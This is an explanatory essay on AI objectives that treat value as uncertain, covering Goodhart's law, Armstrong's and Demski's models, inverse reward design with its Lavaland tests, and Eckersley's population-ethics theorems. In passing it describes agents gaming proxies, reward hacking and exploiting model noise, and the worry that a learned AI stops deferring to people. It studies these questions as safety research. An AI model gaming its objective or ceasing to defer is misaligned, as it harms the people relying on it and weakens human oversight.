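# AI Objectives That Treat Value as Uncertain, and Whether They Avoid Catastrophe

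## The proposal and the concepts it uses

An artificial agent's objective is the rule it uses to rank the outcomes it could bring about. In most formal models, the rule assigns a single number to each outcome, and the agent looks for the action whose consequences score highest. An agent that is unsure how good an outcome is can instead hold a value distribution, which is a set of probabilities for the different values the outcome might have. Such an agent can avoid an outcome it considers probably very good because there is a small chance that the outcome is terrible. This design interests AI safety researchers because they worry that a capable system might pursue a slightly wrong objective until it causes a disaster, and an agent that allows for error about value might stop before then.

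A reader's comment on *Descriptive vs. specifiable values* (2022), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, states the proposal in three sentences, without mathematics. The commenter wants an AI to think, roughly, that a world is 90% likely to be worth N, give or take M, and 10% likely to have a hugely negative value ("-ALOT"), rather than "this world has value of exactly N". The AI would then avoid that world because its value is very low on average. The one reply calls the idea reasonable and links to an objection called updated deference. The objection is, roughly, that an AI unsure of its objective can learn more about it by watching people, but once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer to them.

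The post addresses a different problem, which is what it takes to give an agent particular values, as opposed to describing its behavior in terms of values. Its clearest case is the classic model of an agent, a system that searches for the actions it predicts will lead, in expectation, to the world its utility function scores highest. The utility function is a separate component, so a designer who wants a different world knows, at least roughly, what to change. The comment keeps this model and changes only that component's output. According to the post, a utility function needs a fixed set of possible worlds to score, but the agent has to learn what is possible, and the learning might change its values. A value distribution has the same problem with any outcome the agent has not yet conceived of.

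Eckersley (2019) had already reached this idea through moral philosophy in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. Ethicists have proved several theorems that appear to show that any formal definition of what is good for a population must violate some strong human intuition. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as medical decision support or autonomous weapons, should not use an objective function in the strict mathematical sense, and he explores uncertain objectives as the alternative. His doubt is more fundamental than that of the commenter, who imagines an AI that might be wrong about the value of a world. Eckersley suspects that no single function would be acceptable, however long people worked on it.

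### Utility and expected utility

In this literature, an outcome is a full account of how things turn out, including everything that could matter. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Few actions lead to one outcome for certain, so agents compare actions by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives the textbook example in dollars, where a fair coin that pays $100 on heads is worth $50 on average.

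The usual justification for this recipe is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, which Johnston summarizes in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. The theorem applies to someone who, given any two probability distributions over outcomes, either prefers one or ranks them equally. The preferences must also meet three conditions. They must be transitive, so that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. They must be continuous, which rules out an outcome so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Finally, they must be independent, so that mixing the same third prospect into both options does not reverse a preference. Under these conditions, there is a utility function for which the preferred distribution always has the higher expected utility.

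*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for giving up two of the conditions, completeness and continuity. An agent with incomplete preferences cannot rank every pair of options. With non-Archimedean utilities, one outcome can be worse than another by more than any finite amount, which violates continuity.

The theorem fixes utilities only up to an affine transformation, so adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no decision. A utility of −1000 therefore has meaning only through how far it lies below the alternatives, relative to the differences among them. The theorem supplies a scale for one set of preferences at a time. An agent with a value distribution typically weighs several value hypotheses, each a candidate account of how good every outcome is, and to average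 them it needs a common scale, which the theorem does not provide.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Few researchers expect anyone to write down the right utility function by hand. *What is ambitious value learning?* cites conceptual arguments and experience with specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its objective as written but not as intended. Even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results. Ambitious value learning would instead learn an explicit utility function from human behavior, on the ground that machine learning is good at finding the correct hypothesis in a vast space. The learned function is still an estimate, but an AI that maximizes it treats it as correct.

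A proxy is a measurable objective that stands in for what people actually want. A call center that wants satisfied customers may count the calls each employee closes per hour. At first the count is a rough indicator of good service. Once pay depends on it, employees learn to hang up early. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true goal under strong optimization.

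A single utility score for each world is a proxy too, and a capable AI would search through far more ways of raising it than any employee could. Some of the highest-scoring worlds will be much worse than their scores suggest, and the search favors those worlds. An agent with a value distribution assigns at least some probability to the score being wrong. Whether a mixture of several proxies is more reliable than a single proxy under the same search is a separate question.

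### Doubt about what will happen and doubt about how good it would be

A doctor may be unsure whether a drug will work. Or the doctor may know exactly what the drug does, for example that it adds two years of life under heavy sedation, and be unsure whether those years are good for the patient. More data from drug trials would help with the first kind of uncertainty but would do little to resolve the second.

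Most AI methods for handling uncertainty deal with uncertainty about what will happen. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a numerical reward, and standard methods estimate the average total reward that follows an action. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole spread of possible totals. This sounds similar to the commenter's proposal, but the spread usually comes from chance in the environment, and the method treats the reward for each event as correct. A distributional learner can represent a 90% chance of a reward of 10 and a 10% chance of −1000, but not doubt about whether the outcome rewarded with 10 was really good, unless someone also builds in uncertainty about the reward.

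*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a paper on agents that accept correction, addresses a related danger. A learning agent estimates what each action will lead to and improves its estimates with experience. The paper argues that, for safety, any powerful agent with an imperfect model of the world has to gauge how uncertain each prediction is and discount the action's utility where the uncertainty is high. Otherwise, the agent has an incentive to find and exploit noise in the weak parts of its model. This looks much like Goodhart's law applied to predictions, since an action ranks highest partly because the agent has mispredicted its consequences. The discount would not protect the sedated patient, because the agent predicts that patient's future correctly.

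The commenter's AI would average over both kinds of doubt. For an action a, the expected utility is

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × Σᵢ P(i) × Vᵢ(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability that the action leads to outcome o, P(i) is the probability of value hypothesis i, and Vᵢ(o) is the value of the outcome if that hypothesis is true. (The formula assumes that the outcome gives no clue about which hypothesis is true.) The inner sum is doubt about value and the outer sum is doubt about events. In the arithmetic a tenth is a tenth wherever it comes from.

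Uncertainty about value can't always be separated from uncertainty about what will happen. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study AIXI, an idealized reinforcement learner that weighs a vast class of hypotheses about its environment. They let it assign a utility to each possible history of its actions and observations. But some hypotheses cover only the opening stretch of a history. Suppose one of them spreads 95% of its probability over the possible continuations and leaves 5% unassigned. A common reading treats the missing 5% as a chance of death, so the agent needs a utility for a history that stops. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is as natural to treat the gap as total ignorance. They then compute expected utility with a Choquet integral, a kind of average for imprecise probabilities, which in its cautious form counts the missing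 5% at the worst value that any continuation could have. The two readings can give the same action different values on the same evidence.

### Plan A and plan B

A small example makes the proposal definite. An agent can choose plan A, which is worth 5 for sure. Plan B leads to a world in which every survey shows people healthy and content, and the agent is certain that this is the world it would get. With probability 0.9 the world is as good as it looks and has a value of 10. With probability 0.1 it lacks something that the surveys miss, and its value is very low. How low makes all the difference to an agent that goes by expected utility:

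| Bad value of plan B | Average value of plan B | Choice by expected utility | Choice by most likely value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1000 = −91 | A | B |
| −30 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 | B | B |

An agent that uses only the most likely value compares 10 with 5 and picks plan B both times. It would still pick plan B if the bad value were minus one million. The most likely value is a point estimate, a single number used in place of the whole distribution, so it leaves out the less likely bad value that the commenter cares about.

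The agent's choice switches when the bad value is −40, where plan B also averages 5. With the bad value fixed at −1000, the agent rejects plan B once the chance of the bad case exceeds 1 in 202, about half a percent, so a rough estimate of that chance is usually enough. With a bad value of −30, the limit is 1 in 8, not far above the agent's estimate of 10%, so a modest error would change the decision. The commenter's "give or take M" does not affect the average, because a good value that is equally likely to be 8 or 12 still has a mean of 10.

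The agent needs to know how much better or worse outcomes are, as well as how they rank. Eckersley mentions two forms that an uncertain objective could take: partially ordered preferences, which leave some pairs unranked, and probability distributions over total orders, each of which ranks every outcome against every other. If the orders contain no magnitudes, the agent knows only that plan B beats plan A with probability 0.9 and loses with probability 0.1, whether the bad case has a value of −30 or −1000. The comment's argument depends on the bad case being much worse, so it cannot be made from rankings alone.

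*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* uses Gaussian distributions (bell curves) for the values of two outcomes, x and o, in its derivations. The difference between the values then has a standard deviation of √(K(x,x) + K(o,o) − 2K(x,o)), where K(x,x) and K(o,o) measure how unsure the agent is about each outcome's value and K(x,o) measures how far the two values move together. If the outcomes share the same possible flaw, an agent can be very unsure about both values and still be confident which outcome is better. Gaussians are mathematically convenient, but one would describe plan B poorly. With the bad value at −1000, plan B has a mean of −91 and a standard deviation of 303. Under a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation, the probability that plan B is better than plan A would be about 38%, when it is actually 90%. The probability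 of a value of −1000 or lower would be about one in 740, when it is actually one in ten.

The discussion so far takes the 10% as given, but the evidence for a probability can be strong or weak. GiveWell compares a coin flip with a bet that pays $100 if a little-known business goes public. Someone who thinks the business has a 50% chance of going public gets the same $50 average as for the coin, but on much weaker grounds. It also matters whose probabilities are used. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that if the designer gives the agent its starting probabilities, they are part of the agent, and it makes little sense to judge the agent's behavior by them. The paper judges it by the uncertainty of the designer or of a third party. Suppose an agent gives the −1000 case a probability of 0.001. It values plan B at 8.99 and goes ahead. A designer who puts the probability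 at 0.1 would value the same choice at −91.

Even with the right probabilities, maximizing the average may not be cautious enough. At −30, the agent accepts a one-in-ten chance of a bad world for an average gain of 1 over plan A, and people who would have to live in that world might prefer a more risk-averse rule. The comment also doesn't give a number for "-ALOT", although the agent's choice depends on it. Some writers on AI risk think that almost any difference between an AI's values and what is truly good would destroy everything of value. *But exactly how complex and fragile?* doubts this, and guesses that somewhat wrong values that an AI learns from data would destroy far less than values that a person tried to write down. If so, the worst case might be closer to −30 than to −1000.

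Plan A also simplifies the example, because an agent with a safe option worth 5 can turn plan B down. A real agent may find that every option, including doing nothing, has a bad tail. It would then need a fallback, such as asking people or handing over control. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) gives the agent a mentor to defer to, either a human or a policy that people already know to be safe.

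## What averaging over possible values changes

An agent that averages over possible values rejects plan B when the bad value is −1000, because the average is −91. An agent with no value distribution would do the same if its designer had entered −91 as plan B's score. In any single decision where the agent can't learn more about values, it acts exactly as if it were certain of the average.

### The agent acts on the mean

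In the expected-utility formula, the inner sum Σᵢ P(i) × Vᵢ(o) averages the value of outcome o over the value hypotheses. The result depends only on o, so it can have a name of its own, V̄(o), and the formula becomes

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × V̄(o)

This is the ordinary formula for an agent with one utility function, V̄. The spread of the distribution has dropped out, as the commenter's "give or take M" did. A value distribution can therefore improve a one-off decision only if its mean differs from the number the designer would otherwise have used.

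Armstrong's *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019) gives an example where averaging over possible values is useful. A robot loses 1 point for every turn it takes to reach a flag and 100 points if it runs over a baby. Its map also contains six types of unlabeled objects. A robot given only these penalties scores the objects at zero and drives over them. Armstrong instead has the robot treat the baby as one example of things to avoid. It infers from other labeled examples that about one object in six matters and that crushing one of those loses 10 points. The mean penalty for crushing an unlabeled object is then about 1.67 points, so sparing one is worth a detour of one turn but not two. The best route crosses two objects and has an expected score of about −12.3. If one object in three matters, the mean penalty doubles and the best route crosses only one. The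 value distribution is a way to arrive at the penalty, and a designer who assigned −1.67 to every unlabeled object would get the two-object route without it.

The equivalence no longer holds when the agent can learn. If it could find out whether plan B's world is good before choosing, it would pick B if it is and A if it isn't, for an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. The means of the two plans aren't enough to calculate this figure.

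### Symmetric doubt cancels out

Doubt that points equally in both directions leaves the mean where it was. Armstrong (2019), in *All I know is Goodhart*, proves this for an agent that knows its proxy V and knows that the true goal U may differ from it. Let W = U − V be the unknown correction. Suppose every possible correction W is exactly as probable as its opposite, −W. For a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, the expected true value is

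E(U | π) = E(V | π) + Σ p(W) × E(W | π)

where the sum runs over all possible corrections. The terms for W and −W cancel in pairs, which leaves E(V | π). The agent maximizes the proxy as if it had no doubts at all.

People who worry about Goodhart's law have lopsided doubts. They expect the policy that maximizes the proxy, π_V, to do worse by the true goal than some ordinary default policy π₀. Written out, that is E(U | π₀) > E(U | π_V). Replacing U with V + W and rearranging gives

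E(W | π₀) − E(W | π_V) > C, where C = E(V | π_V) − E(V | π₀)

C can't be negative, because no policy scores higher on V than π_V. So if a correction W meets the condition, −W fails it, and the pairs no longer cancel. The average of the remaining corrections also meets the condition. When the agent adds this average to V, the default policy scores higher than π_V, so the agent will not choose π_V even if it believes nothing else about Goodhart's law.

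Armstrong's example is a nail factory that uses the number of straight pieces of metal as its proxy. If the default policy makes 100 pieces, all nails, and the proxy-maximizing policy makes 10,000 pieces, none of them nails, then C is 9,900. The correction is 0 for the default policy and −10,000 for the proxy-maximizing policy, so the condition holds. C grows as the agent becomes more powerful, and the condition then rules out more corrections.

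The first comment on the post points out that the condition concerns only one policy, so the agent will look for another that games the proxy in a different way. Suppose the agent knows how good the default is, and a third policy makes 9,990 pieces of metal by an unrelated method. If the errors on the two extreme policies are independent, knowing that π_V is bad doesn't change the agent's estimate for the third policy. The third policy's mean stays at 9,990, and the agent picks it. To avoid this, the agent would need a belief about every policy that does suspiciously well on the proxy.

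Uncertainty about value also doesn't obviously give us a reason to expect harm. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong observes that for every true goal that maximizing the proxy harms, there is a mirror-image goal that it advances more than expected. If the proxy is economic output and the true goal is human flourishing, the mirror image is twice output minus flourishing. A commenter replies that the mirror image is contrived, because it contains the proxy. Another suggests that, by default, two things that went together under ordinary conditions will usually stop doing so under extreme ones, and flourishing will then fall back toward its typical level. Armstrong answers that expecting harm still requires some knowledge of what people value, which he tries to state explicitly in his other models.

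### A budget and 1,005 variables

Armstrong (2018), in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, imagines an agent with 1,000 units to spend on 1,005 variables, all of which start at zero. The agent knows that people care about five specific variables and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. Spending x units on a variable raises it to √x, so returns diminish. Some of the 1,000 are "stiff", meaning they take much more spending to raise. Armstrong describes them as needing 40 times the investment, but his results fit a harsher rule, in which the same spending raises a stiff variable only a fortieth as much. The figures here use that rule and 40 stiff variables.

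He compares three objectives: the proxy, which is the mean of the five known variables; the expected mean of all 105 variables that people care about; and the expected minimum of those 105.

| What the agent maximizes | Each known variable | Each ordinary unknown variable | Each stiff unknown variable | Expected mean of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five known variables | 14.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
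| Expected mean of the 105 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.0005 | 1.15 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Averaging over what people might care about improves on the proxy, raising the expected mean from 0.67 to 1.15. Each unknown variable has a one-in-ten chance of mattering, so the agent gives it a tenth of the weight of a known one. But the agent still leaves the stiff variables almost at zero. About four of them matter, and neglecting those four removes only their small contributions to the mean, which less stiff variables easily make up for.

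Under the minimum, if even one neglected stiff variable matters, the result is only as good as that variable. The chance that no stiff variable matters is 90% with one, 35% with ten and 1.4% with 40. When there are few, the agent mostly bets that they are irrelevant. With ten, for example, it raises the ordinary variables to about 0.91 and the stiff ones to about 0.11. At around 40, that bet is too unlikely to succeed, so the agent treats every variable as if people cared about it and spends about 985 of its 1,000 units on the 40 stiff ones.

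The last two agents have the same probabilities and both maximize an average, but they average different things. Each of the cautious agent's value hypotheses includes the claim that value is fragile, so that losing one important thing ruins the rest. That claim makes the agent cautious, and because the agent is uncertain which variables matter, it is cautious about all of them.

If the claim is false and people really care about the mean, the cautious agent achieves about a ninth of what it could have. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, raised this kind of loss in a comment on Armstrong's gridworld post: an AI that never resolves its uncertainty could waste astronomical resources on values people might have had but don't. Armstrong accepts the loss to avoid a likely failure, and thinks it is modest because he believes human values have diminishing returns to resources. The agent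 could also use a softened minimum, which allows some trade-offs.

The model assumes that the agent has a complete list of the quantities people might care about and knows that more of each is never worse. Armstrong acknowledges that a real agent might have no such list, and might suspect that people care about some quantity without knowing whether they want it high or low.

### Valuable, necessary and disastrous variables

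Few people would treat all the things they care about as equally indispensable. Armstrong (2021), in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, sorts the candidates into three groups. Valuable variables simply add up. Necessary variables, such as the existence of conscious minds, have to stay above zero, or else the valuable ones count for nothing. Disastrous variables, such as suffering, cause losses that grow exponentially as they become negative. In each group there are N candidates, of which n matter, and the agent does not know which. A value hypothesis picks out a particular set that matters, and according to that hypothesis the value of an outcome is

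(sum of the valuable variables) × H − Σ exp(−v)

where H is 1 if every necessary variable in the set is above zero and 0 otherwise, and the last sum runs over the disastrous variables v in the set.

After averaging over the hypotheses, a valuable candidate counts for n/N of its face value, and letting one necessary candidate fail reduces the valuable total by a fraction n/N. A disastrous candidate contributes −(n/N) × exp(−v). If 10 candidates out of 100 matter in each group, the agent will let a necessary one fail only if doing so raises the valuable total by more than a ninth. With the same numbers, a disastrous candidate with v = −10 contributes about −2,200, and one with v = −20 contributes about −49 million.

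With penalties this steep, the exact probabilities matter little. If one disastrous candidate in 100 matters instead of one in ten, the variable only has to fall another 2.3 units to incur the same penalty. Armstrong therefore thinks designers can be somewhat careless about n. They still have to include each variable and put it in the right group, because the agent might otherwise sacrifice it without limit.

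He compares this average with a worst-case rule that maximizes value under whichever hypothesis makes it lowest. The worst-case agent never lets a necessary candidate fail, even if only one in a trillion trillion matters. It also behaves strangely once a necessary candidate has fallen below zero. The valuable variables then count for nothing under the worst hypothesis, so the agent would give up almost all of them for the slightest chance of a repair.

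Armstrong concludes that any good reason for using a worst-case rule should instead be included in the average. If someone can say what goes wrong when an agent averages, they can also say how bad that would be, and the designer can add it to the hypotheses. For example, an agent that averages accepts plan B when the bad value is −30. By Armstrong's argument, a designer who is sure that the agent should refuse has learned that −30 is too mild. Any value below −40 would make the agent refuse.

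He says he has not fully proved the claim, and he allows for a practical exception, since people may be so bad at listing their reasons that a crude minimum is safer. A commenter gives a different kind of exception, in which an opponent has laid landmines along every route. The driver can't just assign each spot a probability, because the opponent chose the spots to do the most harm. The driver has to work out the worst arrangement first, and that calculation closely resembles a worst-case rule.

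### A mixture of flawed proxies

*AISC team report* (2023), from the research program AI Safety Camp, gives the general argument for averaging. Unlike an ordinary proxy, the expected true value stays accurate on average even for the action that maximizes it, as long as the true values are drawn from the agent's distribution.

Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, doubts that any real distribution will be that good, partly because the true values may not be among its hypotheses. Maximizing a somewhat wrong utility function is dangerous, and Demski questions why maximizing an average of several would be safe, since the average is also somewhat wrong. Demski grants that the average may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimization, but expects it to fail about as badly in the end.

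*Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), by the philosopher Sven Neth, discusses a model that can be used to check this. The model world has some amount of happiness, x, and some amount of beauty, y. Its true value is x + y, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y be at most 20. The world starts with 3 of each, so it is worth 6. An agent that maximizes only happiness, as a proxy for true value, ends with about 4.25 happiness and no beauty, so the world is then worth about 4.25. The loss of beauty follows from a theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that features missing from the proxy end up at their lowest possible level, because the agent can always trade away a little more of them for something the proxy counts.

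Now suppose the agent assigns probability p to beauty mattering as much as happiness, and the remaining probability to happiness alone mattering. It maximizes the mean, x + p × y. With p at 10%, it stops at 4.18 of happiness and 0.86 of beauty, for a true value of 5.05, which is better than the pure proxy but worse than leaving the world alone. At 25% it reaches 4 and 2, which brings the value back to exactly 6, where it started. As Demski expects, the benefit grows gradually with p, but in this example p must exceed 25% before the agent improves on the starting point. If no hypothesis includes beauty, the average ignores it as well. Neth makes the same point about using several proxies at once.

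Demski's more specific worry concerns the weight of the true hypothesis. This weight determines how the agent trades off that hypothesis against the others, but doesn't guarantee it any share of the resources. Suppose each hypothesis scores outcomes from 0 to 1, and the true one has weight w. An outcome that scores 0 by the true hypothesis and 1 by all the others has a mean score of 1 − w, while an outcome with the opposite scores has a mean of w. So the agent can prefer the outcome that is worst by the true values if w is below one half. It never will if w is above one half and an outcome that scores 1 by the true hypothesis is available. In that case, with w at 0.6, for instance, the true score of its choice is at least a third.

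In the comments, Demski gives the example of an AI that thinks it 50% likely that only paperclips matter and 50% likely that only staples do. The AI could invent an object that serves as both, but if that object takes too much material, the AI does best to fill the universe with whichever single item is more efficient to make, rather than making some of each. If the AI has enough material for 100 paperclips or 100 staples, either plan yields an expected 50 objects that matter. It therefore prefers combined objects if it can make more than 50 of them, which requires each to use less than twice the material of a paperclip.

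Armstrong replied that the one-half threshold applies when value is roughly linear in resources. If the true values drop steeply when some key variable falls too low, maximizing the average will usually protect that variable, even if those values have a small weight. An example shows how far each of them is right. An agent can spend 100 units on people's comfort, or 90 on comfort and 10 on protecting their freedom. The true hypothesis has a weight of 20% throughout.

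| The agent's hypotheses | Average if all 100 go to comfort | Average if 10 go to freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 80%: comfort spending is all that counts. 20% (true): freedom spending is all that counts | 80 | 74 |
| 80%: comfort spending is all that counts. 20% (true): the same, minus 1,000 if freedom gets less than 10 | −100 | 90 |
| 50%: comfort spending is all that counts. 20% (true): minus 1,000 if freedom gets less than 10. 30%: minus 1,000 if freedom gets 10 or more | −100 | −210 |

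In the first row, where values are linear, the agent devotes nothing to freedom, as Demski fears. In the second, the steep loss is enough to make the agent protect freedom at a weight far below one half. Protecting freedom means giving up 10 units for certain, so the agent does it whenever the possible loss is greater than 10 divided by the weight. The loss must exceed 50 at a weight of 20%, or 1,000 at a weight of 1%. In the third row, a more likely hypothesis includes an equally steep loss in the opposite direction, and the agent abandons freedom again. So Armstrong's reply works when the agent can avoid all the steep losses together by giving up a moderate amount of value, but otherwise the outcome depends on the weights.

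Demski thinks the plausible hypotheses will often be compatible, since they all have to fit the same evidence about people. But they agree mostly about familiar situations. An agent that searches hard for a high average will consider unfamiliar plans, where the hypotheses diverge, and may find one that scores extremely high under most of them but terribly under another. Demski adds that a designer doesn't have to use a weighted sum. If the agent multiplied the hypotheses' scores, with the weights as exponents, a zero from any hypothesis would make the product zero.

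### When a single proxy is the best target

Sometimes an agent should act entirely on one hypothesis about what is valuable. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that can stand on a left square, a right square or a center square between them. With probability 50.1%, each turn on the left square is worth 1 point and nothing else counts. With probability 49.9%, the same is true of the right square. The robot's best policy is to go left and stay there forever, even though the probabilities are nearly equal. Someone who cared only about the right square would have accepted a policy of staying on the likelier side before knowing which side that would be, because each side had an equal chance of being the likelier one and switching sides wastes turns in the center.

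That argument depends on several features of the example:

- The hypotheses compete, so a turn spent on one earns nothing for the other.
- Both are equally easy to satisfy, and their scores are on the same scale. Otherwise, a hypothesis with a probability of 1% and scores 100 times as large would count as much as a near certainty.
- The true hypothesis is as likely to get the higher probability as the lower one. Armstrong thinks this often fails in practice, because learning methods tend to favor simple hypotheses, and human values are complicated.
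- Returns don't diminish. If each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the one before, the best policy keeps returning to both squares, however unequal the probabilities.

Adding a compromise option can also change the robot's choice. Suppose another square is worth 0.7 a turn if the left hypothesis is true and 0.5 if the right one is. Its average is about 0.60, which beats 0.501, so the robot goes there and earns something whichever hypothesis is true. But if that square is worth 1.5 under the left hypothesis and −0.1 under the right one, its average is about 0.70, so the robot still chooses it and does harm if the right hypothesis is true.

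Neth gives conditions, none involving probabilities, under which maximizing a single proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it started: some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum now, and every achievable world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The world with 3 of happiness and 3 of beauty meets these conditions, but a world that starts with 2 of each does not, because it is worth 4 and an agent that maximizes happiness alone raises that to 4.25. A proxy can even be as good as the true goal. If happiness and beauty can add up to at most 5 and beauty is worth twice as much, an agent that maximizes beauty alone reaches the best possible world.

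All of these cases assume that the agent can't learn anything more about the true reward. In a comment on Armstrong's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes that if the agent can gather such information, maximizing either the most likely reward or the average one is almost always worse than learning more first. The robot that goes left forever would do much better if it could first ask someone which square matters.

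## Where the distribution comes from and how it can be wrong

Every calculation so far has used given probabilities, such as a 10% chance that plan B's world is terrible. The designer of a real system would have to get these numbers from somewhere, possibly from the objective they have already written down, even if it is flawed.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that drives to a target. She expects it to meet dirt and grass, so she writes a reward that favors reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. Once deployed, the robot comes to a patch of lava. Alice never thought about lava, so the score her reward gives it is arbitrary, and a robot that maximizes the reward as written may drive into it.

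The proposed robot instead treats the written reward as evidence about the reward Alice intended. She presumably chose it because it led to good behavior in the surroundings she had in mind. Many other rewards would have led to the same behavior there, including one with a huge penalty for lava. Her choice gives the robot no reason to favor any of these over the others.

To make this precise, the method describes each path by a list of features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Alice writes the weights w̃, but the weights she intends are w*. Let φ̃ be the average features of the paths that the robot takes when it follows w̃ in the training environment M̃. Then the probability that Alice writes w̃ when she intends w* is

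P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × w*·φ̃)

The product w*·φ̃ measures how good the robot's training behavior is by the intended reward. The number β expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she picks one at random, and at a high β she almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's posterior, which is its distribution over the intended weights after seeing what Alice wrote:

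P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior, the probability the robot gave to w beforehand. Z(w) adds up the exponential term for every reward Alice could have written, so that the probabilities of her possible choices sum to one. Computing it exactly would require solving a planning problem for each of those rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either by sampling a limited number of rewards or by having the robot reason as if it had watched Alice demonstrate the behavior β times.

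Suppose the training ground has two routes to the target, one with six steps over dirt and one with four steps over grass, and each step lowers a route's value to Alice by 1. Her reward sends the robot over the dirt. If she doesn't mind grass, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −4. If she does mind it, and each grass step lowers the value by another 1, the grass route is worth −8. Suppose also that β is 1 and she can choose between only two rewards, one that sends the robot along each route. She then writes the dirt-route reward with probability 88% if she minds grass and 12% if she doesn't. A robot that initially considered the two possibilities equally likely would now assign an 88% probability to her minding grass.

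The same calculation gives the robot no information about lava. Neither route crosses any, so each route's value to Alice is the same whether she would give a lava cell −100, 0 or +100. The robot's posterior for the lava weight therefore equals its prior. Inverse reward design shows the robot which parts of the intended reward are still undetermined, but whoever chose the prior set the probabilities for those parts.

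If the prior for lava's reward is centered on zero, the average penalty is zero, and a robot that maximizes expected utility drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in an appendix that planning with the average reward would discard the uncertainty they had computed. Their robot instead samples reward functions from the posterior and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. Its choices therefore depend on where each reward function has its zero point, which does not affect a robot that plans with the average.

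### Lavaland

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of terrain cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered lava, and compared robots using inverse reward design with a robot that took the written reward literally. There were four conditions:

| Condition | What the robot perceives | Why the written reward fails |
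|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | The lava weight had no effect in training, so it is arbitrary |
| Reward hacking | Readings from two sensors that always agreed in training | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with no indicator for lava | A linear formula fitted to examples of dirt, grass and target gives lava an arbitrary score |
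| Classifier | The verdict of a classifier that knows only dirt, grass and target | The classifier mistakes some lava for the target |

In the first two conditions, the robots using inverse reward design reliably avoided the trap that caught the literal robot. The results for raw observations were much the same, which is more impressive because nobody had given the robot the concept of lava. Lava cells produced unfamiliar readings, and the plausible rewards assigned different values to those readings, so the worst-case rule kept the robot away. Every method did much worse with the classifier. The robot received only the classifier's output, so a lava cell misclassified as the target no longer looked unfamiliar.

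The worst-case rule worked much better when the robot applied it separately at each step than when it applied it once to the whole path. The robot had only a limited sample of possible reward functions. For a whole path, a single sampled function had to give a low value to every risky kind of cell, whereas step by step, different sampled functions could cover different kinds.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state several limits. Their robot avoids everything unfamiliar, good or bad, so it would drive around a pot of gold. The researchers expect that the designer will have to answer follow-up questions. Planning under many candidate rewards is slow, so they used small environments. They modeled Alice's mistakes with a simple statistical model and did not test it on real people, who may err in systematic ways. Lava was also rare in the maps, and some path usually resembled those from training,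 so the robot seldom had to choose between two unfamiliar dangers.

### Conflicting principles and fuzzy concepts

Alice knows what she thinks of lava, and one question would settle it. Eckersley is concerned with doubts that no question to a designer would settle, because people's own principles conflict. One of his examples, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, involves four possible populations:

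1. A population of very happy people, all equally well off.
2. The same people, happier still, plus a huge number of others whose lives are barely worth living. Making people happier and adding worthwhile lives should not make things worse, so this is at least as good as population 1.
3. As many people as in population 2, all equally well off, with lives slightly better than those of the worst-off there. For anyone averse to inequality, this is at least as good as population 2.
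4. The same number of people as in population 3, each a little happier, but still with lives barely worth living. This is better than population 3.

Population 4 must therefore be better than population 1. Many people also believe that some very happy population is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, but no ranking satisfies all four principles.

Eckersley responds by giving the agent probabilities over rankings. Any single ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 25% or more. For a cycle of n principles, at least one is 1/n or more. If the agent may instead leave some pairs unranked, it must leave at least two of the comparisons open, because all but one of them would together determine the last. In both versions, some doubt is unavoidable unless people give up one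 of the principles.

He suggests that a machine-learning model could learn the probabilities from many people's comparisons of real or imagined scenarios. The model's outputs would have to be consistent with a single probability distribution over rankings. For example, if outcome a is better than b with probability 10%, and b is better than c with probability 10%, then a can be better than c with probability at most 20%.

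One of Eckersley's decision rules has the agent take the action most likely to be best if its probability of being best exceeds that of the next most likely action by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Plan B has a 0.9 probability of being best and plan A has 0.1, so unless the required margin is above 0.8, the agent goes ahead with plan B, however low the bad value is.

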